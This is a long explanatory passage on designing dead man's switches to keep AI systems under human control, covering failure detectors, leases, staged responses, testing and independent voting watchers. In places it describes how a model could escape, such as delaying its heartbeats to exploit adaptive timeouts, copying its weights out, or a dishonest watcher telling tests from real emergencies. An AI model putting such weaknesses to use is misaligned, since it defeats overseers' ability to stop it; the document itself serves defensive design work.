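A fixed timeout that works when the network is quiet may be too short when it is busy. Chen and colleagues suggested re-estimating the network's delays and losses from the most recent heartbeats and adjusting the detector's settings to match. *Accrual* detectors, which Hayashibara and colleagues introduced, produce a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. The level rises as the silence continues, and each user of the detector decides what to do at each level.

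In their version, this level is φ (phi). The detector records the gaps between recent heartbeats and calculates their average and spread. Assuming that the gaps follow a bell curve, it then calculates the probability P that a heartbeat would arrive later than now, and sets φ = −log₁₀ P. So φ is 1 if only one gap in ten should last this long, 2 if one in a hundred should, and 3 if one in a thousand should.

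If the gaps average 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, φ reaches 3 after about 75 seconds. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation rises to 20 seconds, φ takes about 122 seconds to reach 3.

The scale of suspicion allows a gradual response. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, one computer assigns jobs to many others. At a low level of suspicion, it stops sending new jobs to the silent machine. At a moderate level, it reassigns that machine's unfinished jobs, and it removes the machine from its list only at a high level.

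The real probability of error can be much higher than φ implies, though. In the experiment between Switzerland and Japan, single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12, even though a threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in a hundred million. The bell curve describes small variations in delay reasonably well, but a lost message doubles the gap between heartbeats, which is nearly impossible under the curve.

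Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the documentation for a data-processing product, explains that its adaptive detector waits through a longer silence before suspecting a machine when the network is slow or unreliable. In a dead man's switch, this prevents false triggers but also gives an escaped system more time before the switch triggers. A system that can delay its own heartbeats may be able to make the network look bad. BFD, a protocol that can detect a broken network link in under 50 milliseconds, has a related weakness. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, it slows down after a link has failed and recovered three times in 15 seconds, which is when the link is least stable. A switch with an adaptive timeout should at least have a fixed maximum.

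There are now many adaptive designs. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, tested 13 detectors on PlanetLab, a research network, varying the heartbeat rate, the load on the machines and the pattern of crashes. (◇P, or "eventually perfect", describes a detector that eventually suspects every crashed machine and no healthy one.) No detector was best under all conditions. When detection could take up to half a second, a design called 2W performed best in 12 of 16 comparisons. It uses a short record of recent heartbeats to catch sudden changes and a long one to track what is normal. With stricter limits, the best detector depended much more on the conditions and on which kind of accuracy mattered.

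Those limits are far shorter than most dead man's switches need. If the timeout is several minutes, the choice between 13 ways of predicting the next heartbeat probably matters less than whether the connection fails for ten minutes every month.

### Leases and two clocks

When a lease runs out, the overseer may want to be sure that the monitored system has stopped. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea of a lease for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. While a workstation held a lease on a file, the server did not let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation stopped responding, the server waited for the lease to expire and then allowed the change. It needed no reply because by then the workstation would no longer be using its old copy.

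An overseer can reason in the same way about an AI system that runs on a lease. But the overseer and the system time the lease on different clocks. If the overseer's clock runs fast or the system's clock runs slow, the overseer may assume that the system has stopped while it is still running. The opposite errors don't cause this problem, because the system then stops earlier than the overseer expects.

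If a lease lasts ten minutes and each clock may be wrong by up to 1%, the overseer must count about 10.2 minutes before treating the lease as over. A system clock that runs 1% slow shows ten minutes when 10 ÷ 0.99, or about 10.1 minutes, have passed. By then, an overseer's clock that runs 1% fast shows 10.1 × 1.01, or about 10.2 minutes. For a seven-day lease with the same clock errors, the extra wait is nearly three and a half hours. If there is no known limit on the clock errors, no wait is guaranteed to be long enough.

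*Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000) describes a system in which a computer counts its lease from when it sent the request, not from when it received the reply. Suppose the computer requests a ten-minute lease at 12:00:00, the server grants it at 12:00:05, and the reply arrives at 12:00:40. The computer stops at 12:10:00 by its own clock. The server counts 10.2 minutes from its reply and reaches 12:10:17, so the computer stops first. If the computer counted from 12:00:40, it would run until 12:10:40, after the server had treated the lease as expired. For the same reason, the server must not grant a renewal once it has started counting out the old lease.

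Burns and colleagues also let a computer that can't renew its lease use the last part of it to save unfinished work. An AI training run could do the same, so that a false trigger would destroy less work.

Choosing a lease length involves a similar tradeoff to choosing a timeout. A shorter lease reduces the wait after its holder fails but requires more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that with ten-second leases, their file server handled only 4.5% more traffic than it would have with leases that never expired, so longer leases could have reduced traffic only slightly.

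That result depends on renewals being automatic and taking little effort. If an engineer has to approve each one, a weekly lease needs 52 approvals a year, a daily one 365 and an hourly one 8,760. With hourly renewals, she would probably be checking very little by the end of the year. A company could use two leases, an hourly one that a program renews as long as its automatic checks pass, and a weekly one that an engineer renews. The head start would then be about an hour if the automatic checks catch the problem at the next renewal, and up to a week if only the engineer catches it.

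## The response: stopping, warning, handing over or retaliating

When the timeout expires, the watcher acts. Most of the switches described so far cut the power, which suits a train or a cluster of processors. But a drone that cut its engine in mid-air would crash, and a country under nuclear attack may want to retaliate. The main responses differ in what they need, whether anyone can undo them, and how much harm a false trigger does.

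| Response | What it needs | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state in which the stopped machine is harmless | Usually, by restarting | Lost work and idle equipment |
| Fall back to a limited mode | Enough working parts to run the reduced version | Yes | Slower or narrower service |
| Reset and restore | A saved copy from before the trouble began | Not the work done since the copy | Minutes or hours of work |
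| Notify people | Somebody awake who can do something | Yes, with a second message | A wasted call, and perhaps less attention next time |
| Transfer control | A successor who is ready and knows he is in charge | Only with another handover | Two people in charge, or nobody |
| Release information | A copy that the owner's enemies can't reach | No | A secret lost for good |
| Retaliate | Weapons that survive the attack | No | Possibly a war |

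Stopping a cluster loses fairly little work if the company saves often. If a training run saves a copy every three hours, a sudden blackout destroys an hour and a half of work on average, and restarting takes more time. The blackout also wipes the machines' working memory, which may have held the best evidence of whether an intruder was there. Any hospitals or other businesses that rely on the model lose access to it too.

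Restoring a saved copy works very well after an accidental freeze, which is why so many small computers have a watchdog timer. It works less well against an intruder, because if the break-in happened on Tuesday and the company restores Wednesday's copy, it also restores the intruder's way in. Restoring an AI model that learned to misbehave during training has a similar problem, because the same weights produce the same behaviour.

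### When a drone loses its link

A remotely piloted aircraft can't safely stop in the air, so it has a *lost-link procedure*, a flight it makes by itself when the pilot's commands no longer reach it. In 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border with the Predator B, a large drone. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that if one lost contact, it was supposed to fly through a series of emergency waypoints to a safe area and circle there. In this limited mode, the aircraft gives up its patrol but stays in the air, which gives the crew time to reconnect before the fuel runs out.

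On 25 April 2006, one of these drones crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The flight had started late because the crew had trouble connecting the aircraft to one of the two control consoles, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The consoles also had a history of locking up. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had switched control between consoles without following the checklist and had accidentally shut off the fuel. An instructor should have been in the control station but was in another building. By the time he came in, the station was off and the aircraft had entered its lost-link procedure, according to Aviation Accident Summaries.

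The aircraft switched to its emergency plan, but the plan required a running engine. A designer choosing a response has to consider which parts will still work after the kind of accident that triggers the response.

The safest response can also change from one moment to the next. A U.S. Air Force report describes a Predator that lost its link on a runway in April 2015. At high speed, its programmed response was to take off by itself, presumably because it might not have had enough runway left to stop. The crew had an emergency procedure for a lost link near the ground, but one crew member was slow to carry it out. During the delay, the link briefly returned and delivered the pilot's command for right rudder. The aircraft swerved across the centreline towards the edge of the runway, and the link failed again. A takeoff was now very unlikely to succeed, and the drone ran onto rough ground,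 which tore off its landing gear and tails.

The brief return of the signal did more harm here than continued silence might have done. A switch therefore needs a rule for what to do if the signal returns partway through the response. For example, the machine could ignore new commands until the link has been steady for some time.

### Handing over control

Even a lasting recovery can go wrong if the people who regain control don't know they have it. In March 2016 the crew of another Predator lost the link to the aircraft. Defense Daily (2017) reports that control returned, but the ground station didn't alert the crew. They left the flight controls as they were, and the aircraft descended into the ground. Air Force investigators also blamed unclear guidance on emergency procedures.

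The Nogales crash also began with a handover, from one console to the other. For a transfer to be safe, the new controller must know that he is in charge and have his controls in the right positions, and the old controller must have stopped issuing commands. For example, a switch might give a deputy control of the cluster when the chief engineer fails to check in. If she has only lost her phone signal, she may keep issuing orders from her laptop while the deputy issues different ones. The company could avoid this by giving her authority for a fixed term, as a lease, and waiting for it to expire before the deputy takes over.

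### Warnings that people learn to ignore

Notifying someone is the least disruptive response and the easiest to take back. However, notifying them at every silence can produce useless warnings, and a person who keeps getting these may respond more slowly to the next one, an effect known as *alarm fatigue*.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. They timed how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm when no nurse or doctor was already there. About 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 99% on the general ward, required no action.

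In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes when a patient's equipment had given fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slowest quarter of responses took more than about 18 minutes after fewer than 30 needless alarms and more than about 58 minutes after 80 or more.

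This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the figure of 16 minutes comes from only 27 alarms and the study was too small to adjust for workload. A nurse with a very sick patient may have both more alarms and less time to answer them. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a larger study that did adjust for several such factors. It covered 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action, and found that needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times.

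But the nurses in that study did respond faster when they had reason to take an alarm seriously. They took about half as long if the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention (5.5 minutes instead of 10.7). For alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm they took 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms. Perhaps people mostly learn which alarms usually matter, rather than getting tired of alarms in general.

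An engineer paged at every silence would learn that too. In the earlier illustration, 500 of the 501 silences had ordinary causes, so she would have little reason to rush to her desk for the one that didn't. A different alarm might help for rarer and more worrying cases, such as heartbeats stopping while outgoing traffic rises.

### Warn, restrict, stop

A staged response starts mildly and becomes more severe as the silence continues. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, an account of a workshop on emergency messages to phones, mentions a similar idea for public alerts, which would intensify from green through yellow to red. Staging makes most sense for hazards that build up over time, unlike an earthquake, which leaves little time for a yellow alert. It suits a silence because the longer one lasts, the less likely it is to be an ordinary fault.

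The cluster from the discussion of timeouts sends a heartbeat every minute. Cutting the power after three missed heartbeats would cause about 125 false triggers in ten years, at $100,000 each, for a total of $12.5 million. If the watcher instead paged the engineer and blocked the cluster's outgoing connection after three misses, and cut the power only after eleven, the total would fall to $865,000. The 125 needless blocks would cost $625,000, assuming $5,000 each, and about 2.4 mistaken power cuts would add $240,000.

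If a model stopped the heartbeats and began copying its weights to an outside machine, blocking its network connection would still interrupt the transfer after about a quarter of the file. The benefit depends on the main danger requiring that connection. A model that was damaging the company's own files could continue for another eight minutes.

The block has to be applied by network equipment outside the cluster, where the model can't easily remove it. It also has to let heartbeats through, or it would keep the cluster silent and guarantee a power cut eight minutes later. The exception for heartbeats can be limited to 100 bytes a minute, a rate at which one terabyte of weights would take about 19,000 years to leak out.

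The first stage shouldn't start too early either. On the same network, paging the engineer after only two misses would wake them with false alarms more than once a week.

### Perimeter

Responding in stages helps little when the response can't be undone. A journalist might arrange for documents to be released if she stops checking in, but if it turns out she was only in hospital, the documents can't be made secret again. Cryptography can prevent one keeper from releasing them alone, but it can't reverse a release.

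Retaliation is the extreme case. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, to make sure that it could strike back after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, described it with the help of Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. The blog Isegoria and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* give the conditions that had to hold before a launch:

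1. A high official had switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors indicated that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
3. The communication links to the General Staff's war room were dead. If they still worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down.
4. Whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who now had the authority to launch, decided to do so.

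According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, command missiles would then have flown over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. Beudot writes that the system went on duty in 1985.

The link to the General Staff was the sign of life, but losing it was not enough on its own to trigger the system, so a worker who cut the wrong cable in peacetime could not have started a war. The extra conditions made false triggers less likely but missed triggers more likely, since a surprise attack might have come before any official switched the system on.

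The last safeguard, perhaps a weak one, would have been a soldier alone underground, with a checklist in front of him and every instrument indicating that his country was gone. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Much about Perimeter remains uncertain. RAND, an American research organisation, calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which could describe either a junior officer in a bunker or a machine that needs no officer. Its present state is also unclear. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that it was still in place on a lower level of alert, but that senior American and Russian officials were reluctant to discuss it. Even Yarynich wasn't sure whether the final control was a button, a key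 or some other switch. RAND counts a mistaken signal from Perimeter among three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

### Why a secret switch cannot deter

The Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about Perimeter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* objecting that a doomsday machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. If American planners in 1986 had believed that killing the leaders in Moscow would prevent any retaliation, a switch they had never heard of could not have changed their minds. It would only have destroyed their country after they attacked.

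The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation for the secrecy. The Soviets were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, but they also built it "to deter themselves". The idea is that a leader who sees a missile warning can wait to find out whether it is real if he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Only his own side needs to know about the system for this to work. This is a decent argument for the switch, but the switch could also have ended the world by mistake, and nobody can say whether it reduced the overall risk.

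### The letters of last resort

Britain relies on people both to choose the response and to judge when it is needed. A new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each of the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, and each letter goes into a safe inside another safe. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) explains that the crew opens the letter only after concluding that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. Otherwise the letter is destroyed unread when the next prime minister takes office.

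Forces News lists four instructions that a letter is believed to contain: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. Nobody has confirmed the list. Ashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that when the newsletter 20 Working Days made a freedom of information request in 2026, the Ministry of Defence replied that it held no information on the options.

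In this arrangement, the sign of life is contact with the government, the watcher is the crew, and the first response is only to read a letter. Orders can reach a submarine by several routes and frequencies, with backup systems (Gower, 2019, *United Kingdom*), so silence is better evidence than one dead radio would be. The UK Defence Journal points out that the commander and crew need no code from outside to launch. The crew could therefore still fire the missiles after everyone in London had died, but no code would stop them if they had misread the silence.

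The prime minister decides calmly but without knowing who might attack or why, while the Soviet officer would have known a bit more about the attack but would have had to decide under extreme stress. The letters can also deter in a way that Perimeter could not, since every government knows that they exist. An enemy can't read them in advance, so it can't count on an order not to retaliate.

### Faults in a switch that rarely acts

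As far as anyone knows, neither Perimeter nor a letter of last resort has ever had to work in a real emergency. Drivers use their brakes constantly, so they notice most faults within a day or two, but a switch that sits idle for years can break without anyone noticing until it fails in an emergency.

Regular tests limit how long such a fault stays hidden. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The fraction of time the switch is broken is therefore roughly the fault rate multiplied by half the test interval. Golay (2005) derives this formula in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*. If faults are unrelated to emergencies, a switch with 0.1 faults a year would be useless in about one emergency in 20 with yearly tests (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%) and one in 240 with monthly tests (about 0.4%).

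Testing too often reduces protection, because a switch often can't work during a test. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) added this lost time to the formula in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the US nuclear regulator. If λ is the fault rate, T the time between tests and τ the length of a test, the switch is out of action for about λT/2 + τ/T of the time. This share is smallest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a switch with 0.1 faults a year and a one-hour test, the best interval is about 17 days.

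| Time between tests | Share of the time out of action |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0% |
| 1 month | 0.55% |
| 17 days | 0.48% |
| 1 week | 0.69% |
| 1 day | 4.2% |

Any interval from a week to a month is nearly as good as the optimum, so the company doesn't need to know the fault rate precisely. But the formula leaves out any damage done by the tests themselves. Golay lists ways tests can do damage, such as wearing out parts or introducing new defects, and considers human errors typically the most important. If an engineer disconnects the weekly timer to test it and forgets to reconnect it, the fault may last until the next test.

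The formula also covers only faults that a test can reveal. Inspecting the Tangara pedal more often would not have helped at Waterfall, because the inspection never checked whether a collapsed driver's legs would release it.

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, had a dead man's switch with several hidden faults. The switch was part of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. It was designed to drive blades through the drill pipe and seal the well if the rig's power, communication and hydraulic lines all failed. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could start it.

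The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that bad wiring had drained a battery in the blue pod, which disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, miswiring made a valve's two coils oppose each other instead of working together. If both coils had been powered, the valve would have stayed shut. The switch probably worked only because another battery had also run down, which disabled one coil and let the other open the valve alone.

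The blades then met a pipe that had buckled off-centre, and they could not cut it completely. The crew had closed the well with a different valve a few minutes earlier, and the board thought the resulting pressure difference had most likely bent the pipe. The blades punctured it, and the oil began to flow again. Earlier investigations had reached other conclusions about when the blades closed, and the board accepted that the evidence didn't rule all of them out.

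At the time, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the switch. The board warned that even the tests introduced afterwards could miss the same wiring faults. A test with a straight pipe would not have revealed the buckling either.

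## Spreading the watch over independent outside systems

The simplest dead man's switch has only one watcher, and nobody expects a regular signal from it. If the watcher fails, the overseer gets no alert, just as when all is well. Monthly tests can find the failure within weeks, but the watcher can miss an emergency an hour after it fails.

### The alarm system that went quiet

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight eastern US states and Ontario. It cost $6 billion or more by some estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Earlier that afternoon, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had lost their alarm system without knowing it.

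The operators relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever something important changed on the grid, such as a power line shutting off. Shortly after 14:14 the software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The operators received no more alarms, so the grid appeared to them to have no problems. Most of the control system kept working and even sent correct data to neighbouring companies.

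At 14:41 the server that ran the company's alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm software was still stalled after the move, and 13 minutes later the backup server failed too. Each failure automatically paged the computer staff, but they didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 they finished restarting the first server, and its diagnostics confirmed that all the expected programs were running. The alarm program was running but still stalled, which the computer staff didn't learn until an operator told them at 15:42.

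By then three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut off, and as each one failed the others had to carry more power. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility had phoned about a line that had briefly shut off, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the information. Many of the control room's paper charts showed straight lines because their pens kept repeating the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

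*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by the grid's reliability council, NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. That seems fair, because the alarm software had failed before and FirstEnergy could have had a system that warned the operators when it did. The company had a kind of monitor for its servers, which is why the pages went out, but nothing checked whether alarms were still reaching the control room.

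### A test alert that never stops

Computer engineers now guard against this by constantly sending test alerts to a service outside the company. If the alerts stop, that service raises the alarm. Allawala's *Monitoring reliably at scale* (May 2026) describes how the home-rental company Airbnb does this.

Airbnb found that its monitoring ran on the same shared computers and network as the services it monitored. A failure there could have blanked the engineers' screens and stopped the alerts when they needed them. The engineers moved the monitoring to its own groups of machines and built a separate network route for its data. They also added a second set of monitoring programs, on isolated machines in different locations, only to monitor the first.

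The second set also needed something to watch it, but a third set would have needed a fourth, and so on. Instead, the second set has one alert that stays on while the programs are collecting data properly. A program continuously sends this alert to a message service at Amazon, where an alarm tracks how many messages arrive. If they stop, the alarm pages the engineer on duty. A message arrives only if the data collection, the alert and the sending program are all working, so a failure in any of them sets off the alarm.

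In Ohio, a test alert sent through the alarm software would probably have stopped soon after 14:14. A plain heartbeat from the server would have been much less useful, because it would have continued until 14:41 and resumed after the restart at 15:08, while the operators still had no alarms.

But the Amazon alarm is again a single watcher, and if it failed, Airbnb might not find out until it needed the alarm. Two outside services could watch each other, so that both would have to fail at about the same time for a warning to be lost. A person can also serve as the last check. If the engineer on duty expects a test page every Monday at nine, she can investigate when it doesn't come.

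What happens to the monitored systems can still disrupt monitoring that runs elsewhere. Meta reported in 2023 that when thousands of disconnected systems came back at once after its big 2021 outage, some monitoring systems faced four to ten times their usual daily peak load. The company's monitoring worked poorly for several hours, when its engineers most needed it.

### Five watchers and a vote

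A company that doesn't want to depend on one watcher can use several and make them vote. Suppose five watchers receive the heartbeats from the AI cluster in the earlier examples. Each has a 2% chance per week of wrongly registering silence, and a 10% chance of failing to act when the heartbeats really stop. For now, assume the watchers' errors are independent.

If cutting the power takes three votes, a false trigger requires at least three watchers to be wrong in the same week. The chance that three particular watchers are wrong and the other two are right is 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.00077%. There are ten ways to pick three watchers out of five, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 0.0077%. Including the cases where four or five are wrong brings the total to 0.0078%. The chance of a missed trigger, where fewer than three watchers act on a real silence, is 0.86% by the same method.

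| Votes needed, out of five | False triggers per week | Average time between false triggers | Real losses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10 weeks | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 5 years | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 250 years | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 24,000 years | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 6 million years | 41% |

A single watcher would cause a false trigger about once a year and miss 10% of real losses. Requiring two, three or four votes out of five is better on both counts. Requiring only one vote makes false triggers nearly five times as common as with a single watcher, and requiring all five means that any one of them can cause a miss. (The table counts two errors in the same week as simultaneous. If most errors last only minutes, they will rarely overlap, and false triggers will be rarer than the table suggests.)

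The best rule depends on how much a missed trigger would cost. Under the earlier assumptions, a false trigger costs $100,000 and the company really loses control once in ten years. Over those ten years, the two-vote rule causes about two false triggers and the three-vote rule almost none, so the three-vote rule saves $196,000. But it is also 0.81 percentage points more likely to miss the one real loss, so it is cheaper only if a miss would cost less than about $24 million. By the same reasoning, acting on a single vote makes sense only if a miss would cost more than about $10.7 billion. A miss could not plausibly cost a web shop that much, but some people who worry about AI would expect a miss there to cost more.

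### When all five fail together

The 250-year figure depends on the watchers making their mistakes independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts together. Suppose that, on top of the watchers' separate errors, there is a 1% chance each week that a single event makes all five lose the heartbeats at once, such as a fault in the one router that carries every heartbeat out of the cluster.

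With three votes needed, the chance of a false trigger rises from 0.008% to 1.01% a week, or from once in 250 years to once in two years. Requiring all five votes lowers it only to 1.00%, because in a shared outage all five watchers vote the same way. Adding two watchers and requiring four votes out of seven also barely reduces false triggers, although it reduces missed triggers to 0.27%. If the company instead made the shared outage ten times rarer, perhaps by sending heartbeats through a second router, it would have a false trigger about once in 18 years.

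A shared fault can also make all the watchers miss a trigger. If there is a 1% chance that a software bug stops all five watchers from acting, the one-vote rule misses about 1% of real losses, instead of the 0.001% calculated for independent failures.

Several things need to be separate before five watchers count as five:

- **Power.** Watchers in different buildings may still depend on the same substation.
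- **Networks.** Two telephone companies may rent space in the same cable, and the digger that cuts it disconnects the customers of both.
- **Cloud providers.** If all five watchers run on one provider's machines, a fault in its login system could disable them all, even in different cities.
- **Software.** Five copies of one program have the same bugs, and may all install the same bad update on the same night.
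- **Staff.** One administrator with the passwords to all five can misconfigure them in an afternoon, by mistake or on purpose.
- **Legal jurisdictions.** If every watcher is in the same country, one court order can switch them all off.

Full separation is expensive, and some of it is hard to check, since a company may not know which cables its suppliers rent. Staggering updates is cheaper. Airbnb's engineers allow only one major change at a time to the clusters that run their monitoring, and try changes on less important clusters first. A company with five watchers could update them a week apart, so that a bad update would affect one before the others received it.

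### Counting the votes

Something also has to count the votes, and if a single computer does it, the company depends on one machine again. Simple wiring can count them instead. If five switches are placed one after another on the power cable and each watcher controls one, any watcher can cut the power. If the switches are on five parallel wires, current flows until all five have opened.

The three-vote rule needs ten parallel wires, one for each possible trio of watchers. Each wire has three switches in series, one for each member of its trio. Current flows as long as at least three watchers keep their switches closed, because at least one wire is then complete. Once three watchers open theirs, every wire is broken and the current stops. The circuit is clumsy, with 30 switches, six for each watcher, but it needs no software.

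The designer also has to decide what happens when a watcher dies. If the switches stay closed only while the watcher sends a signal, a dead watcher counts as a vote to cut the power, which makes false triggers more likely. If they open only on command, it counts as a vote to leave the power on, which makes missed triggers more likely.

### A split network

A broken cable may cut off some watchers but not others. Suppose the cluster and two of its watchers are in Europe, the other three are in America, and the connection across the Atlantic fails. The cluster is fine, and the two European watchers still receive its heartbeats, but the three American ones stop receiving them and vote to cut the power.

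If the switch cuts off the cluster only when it receives three votes, the cluster keeps running, because the votes have to cross the same broken connection. That's the right result here, but the cluster would also keep running if an intruder had taken it over and broken the connection. If the switch needs three watchers to keep sending permission to run, it receives only two permissions and cuts off a healthy cluster. This is the earlier difference between a heartbeat and a lease, applied to a group. Moving one watcher from America to Europe would prevent this false trigger, but a fault inside Europe could then disconnect three watchers.

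A network split is more dangerous when the response is to hand over control. Suppose there are five watchers and two votes are enough to put a deputy in charge. If the network splits, two watchers on one side could appoint the deputy while the three on the other side still recognise the chief engineer. Requiring votes from more than half of the watchers prevents this, because only one side of a split can have a majority. But if the network breaks into groups of two, two and one watchers, no group has a majority and nobody can take over until somebody repairs the network.

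### Asking through other members

A watcher that gets no answer can ask others to try before it votes. In 2001 Gupta, Chandra and Goldszmidt, in *On Scalable and Efficient Distributed Failure Detectors*, described a method for large groups of computers that check on each other. It works in rounds of fixed length:

1. Each computer picks another at random and sends it a short message, a *ping*, which it should answer at once.
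2. If no answer comes in time, the first computer picks a few others at random and asks them to ping the silent one. Any helper that gets an answer passes it back.
3. If no answer has come back by any route when the round ends, the first computer declares the silent one failed.

The detour helps because a fault on the direct connection may not affect the connections through helpers. Suppose the network loses 1% of messages and 1% of helpers are down at any moment. A direct ping and its answer are two messages, so the exchange fails 2% of the time. A detour through one helper needs four messages to arrive and the helper to be working, so it fails 4.9% of the time. But the direct exchange and detours through three helpers all fail together about once in 430,000 tries.

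The method also uses few messages. If 1,000 computers all sent heartbeats to each other, each round would take 999,000 messages. With random pings and three helpers, a round takes about 2,000 when nothing is wrong and at most 14,000. When a computer crashes, another one notices after about 1.6 rounds on average, whatever the size of the group.

That is only an average, though. In any round there's a 37% chance that nobody picks the crashed computer, and about one crash in 150 goes unchecked for five rounds. Gupta and colleagues left a guaranteed limit as an open question. A dead man's switch with five watchers doesn't have this problem, because each watcher can ping the cluster every round and use the others only for the detour.

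The figure of one in 430,000 again assumes that messages get lost independently. Gupta and colleagues anticipated objections to this assumption and defended it partly on the grounds that their method picks helpers at random and leaves seconds between rounds. In the Atlantic example, an American watcher that asked only American helpers would get no answer. Asking a European helper would work only if there were another route to Europe, such as a satellite link.

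### Broken and dishonest watchers

Gupta and colleagues also assumed that computers may crash but never send false messages. A helper with a dishonest owner, or one taken over by an intruder, could falsely report that the cluster had answered. The signed nonces described earlier prevent this if the watcher that started the check chooses the nonce, because the helper can then only pass on the cluster's answer or withhold it. One honest helper with a working connection is enough to deliver the answer.

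Votes are harder to protect, because the other watchers can't easily verify that one of them received no heartbeats. The table below shows how the three-vote rule performs when some of the five watchers always vote the same way, whether because of a fault or on purpose. The rest make independent errors at the same rates as before.

| Watchers that always vote the same way | If they always vote to cut: false triggers per week | If they never vote to cut: real losses missed |
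|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 1 | 0.23% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 27% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

One faulty watcher cannot decide the outcome alone, but it makes the system noticeably less reliable. If it always votes to cut, the company can expect a false trigger about once every eight years. The company will probably discover the fault long before then, because a vote to cut stands out when everything else is normal. A watcher that never votes to cut looks healthy until the company needs it, much like FirstEnergy's alarm software.

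The company can find a watcher that would fail to vote by withholding heartbeats from one watcher at a time and checking that it votes to cut the power. One vote isn't enough to do so, so the power stays on during the test. This catches faults, but a dishonest watcher might pass the test and still fail to vote in an emergency. If it can ask the others whether they are still receiving heartbeats, it can distinguish between a test, when only it has lost them, and a real loss of control.

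Requiring fewer votes makes it harder for dishonest watchers to block the switch and easier for them to set it off. With a two-vote rule, any two of the five watchers can cut the power whenever they like, but preventing a cut takes four. With a three-vote rule, it takes three to do either.

This assumes that each watcher gives one vote to one counter. If the watchers must agree by messaging each other, a dishonest one can send "cut" to some and "carry on" to others. Around 1980, computer scientists proved that without signatures, such a group must have more than three times as many members as dishonest members. Five watchers could then tolerate only one dishonest member, and tolerating two would take seven watchers. Signatures loosen this requirement because honest watchers can compare the signed messages and find the contradiction.

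### Two lines from a burglar alarm

Burglar alarms have many of the same problems, and a burglar may also cut the phone line before breaking in. The centre that monitors a shop's alarm therefore has to treat silence as a possible attack. BSI's *Alarm systems* (2018), the British edition of a European standard, sets requirements for the connection between the alarm and the centre, including protection against *substitution*, in which an intruder replaces the alarm's messages with false ones.

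The standard has six categories for systems with one connection and four for systems with two. *Guidance on fire alarm routing connections to an ARC and relevant standards* (2023), from the British fire industry's trade association, the FIA, gives time limits for reporting a failed connection that range from 32 days to 90 seconds. In one single-connection category the limit is 25 hours, so if a burglar cut the line at noon on Saturday, the centre might not know until 1 p.m. on Sunday.

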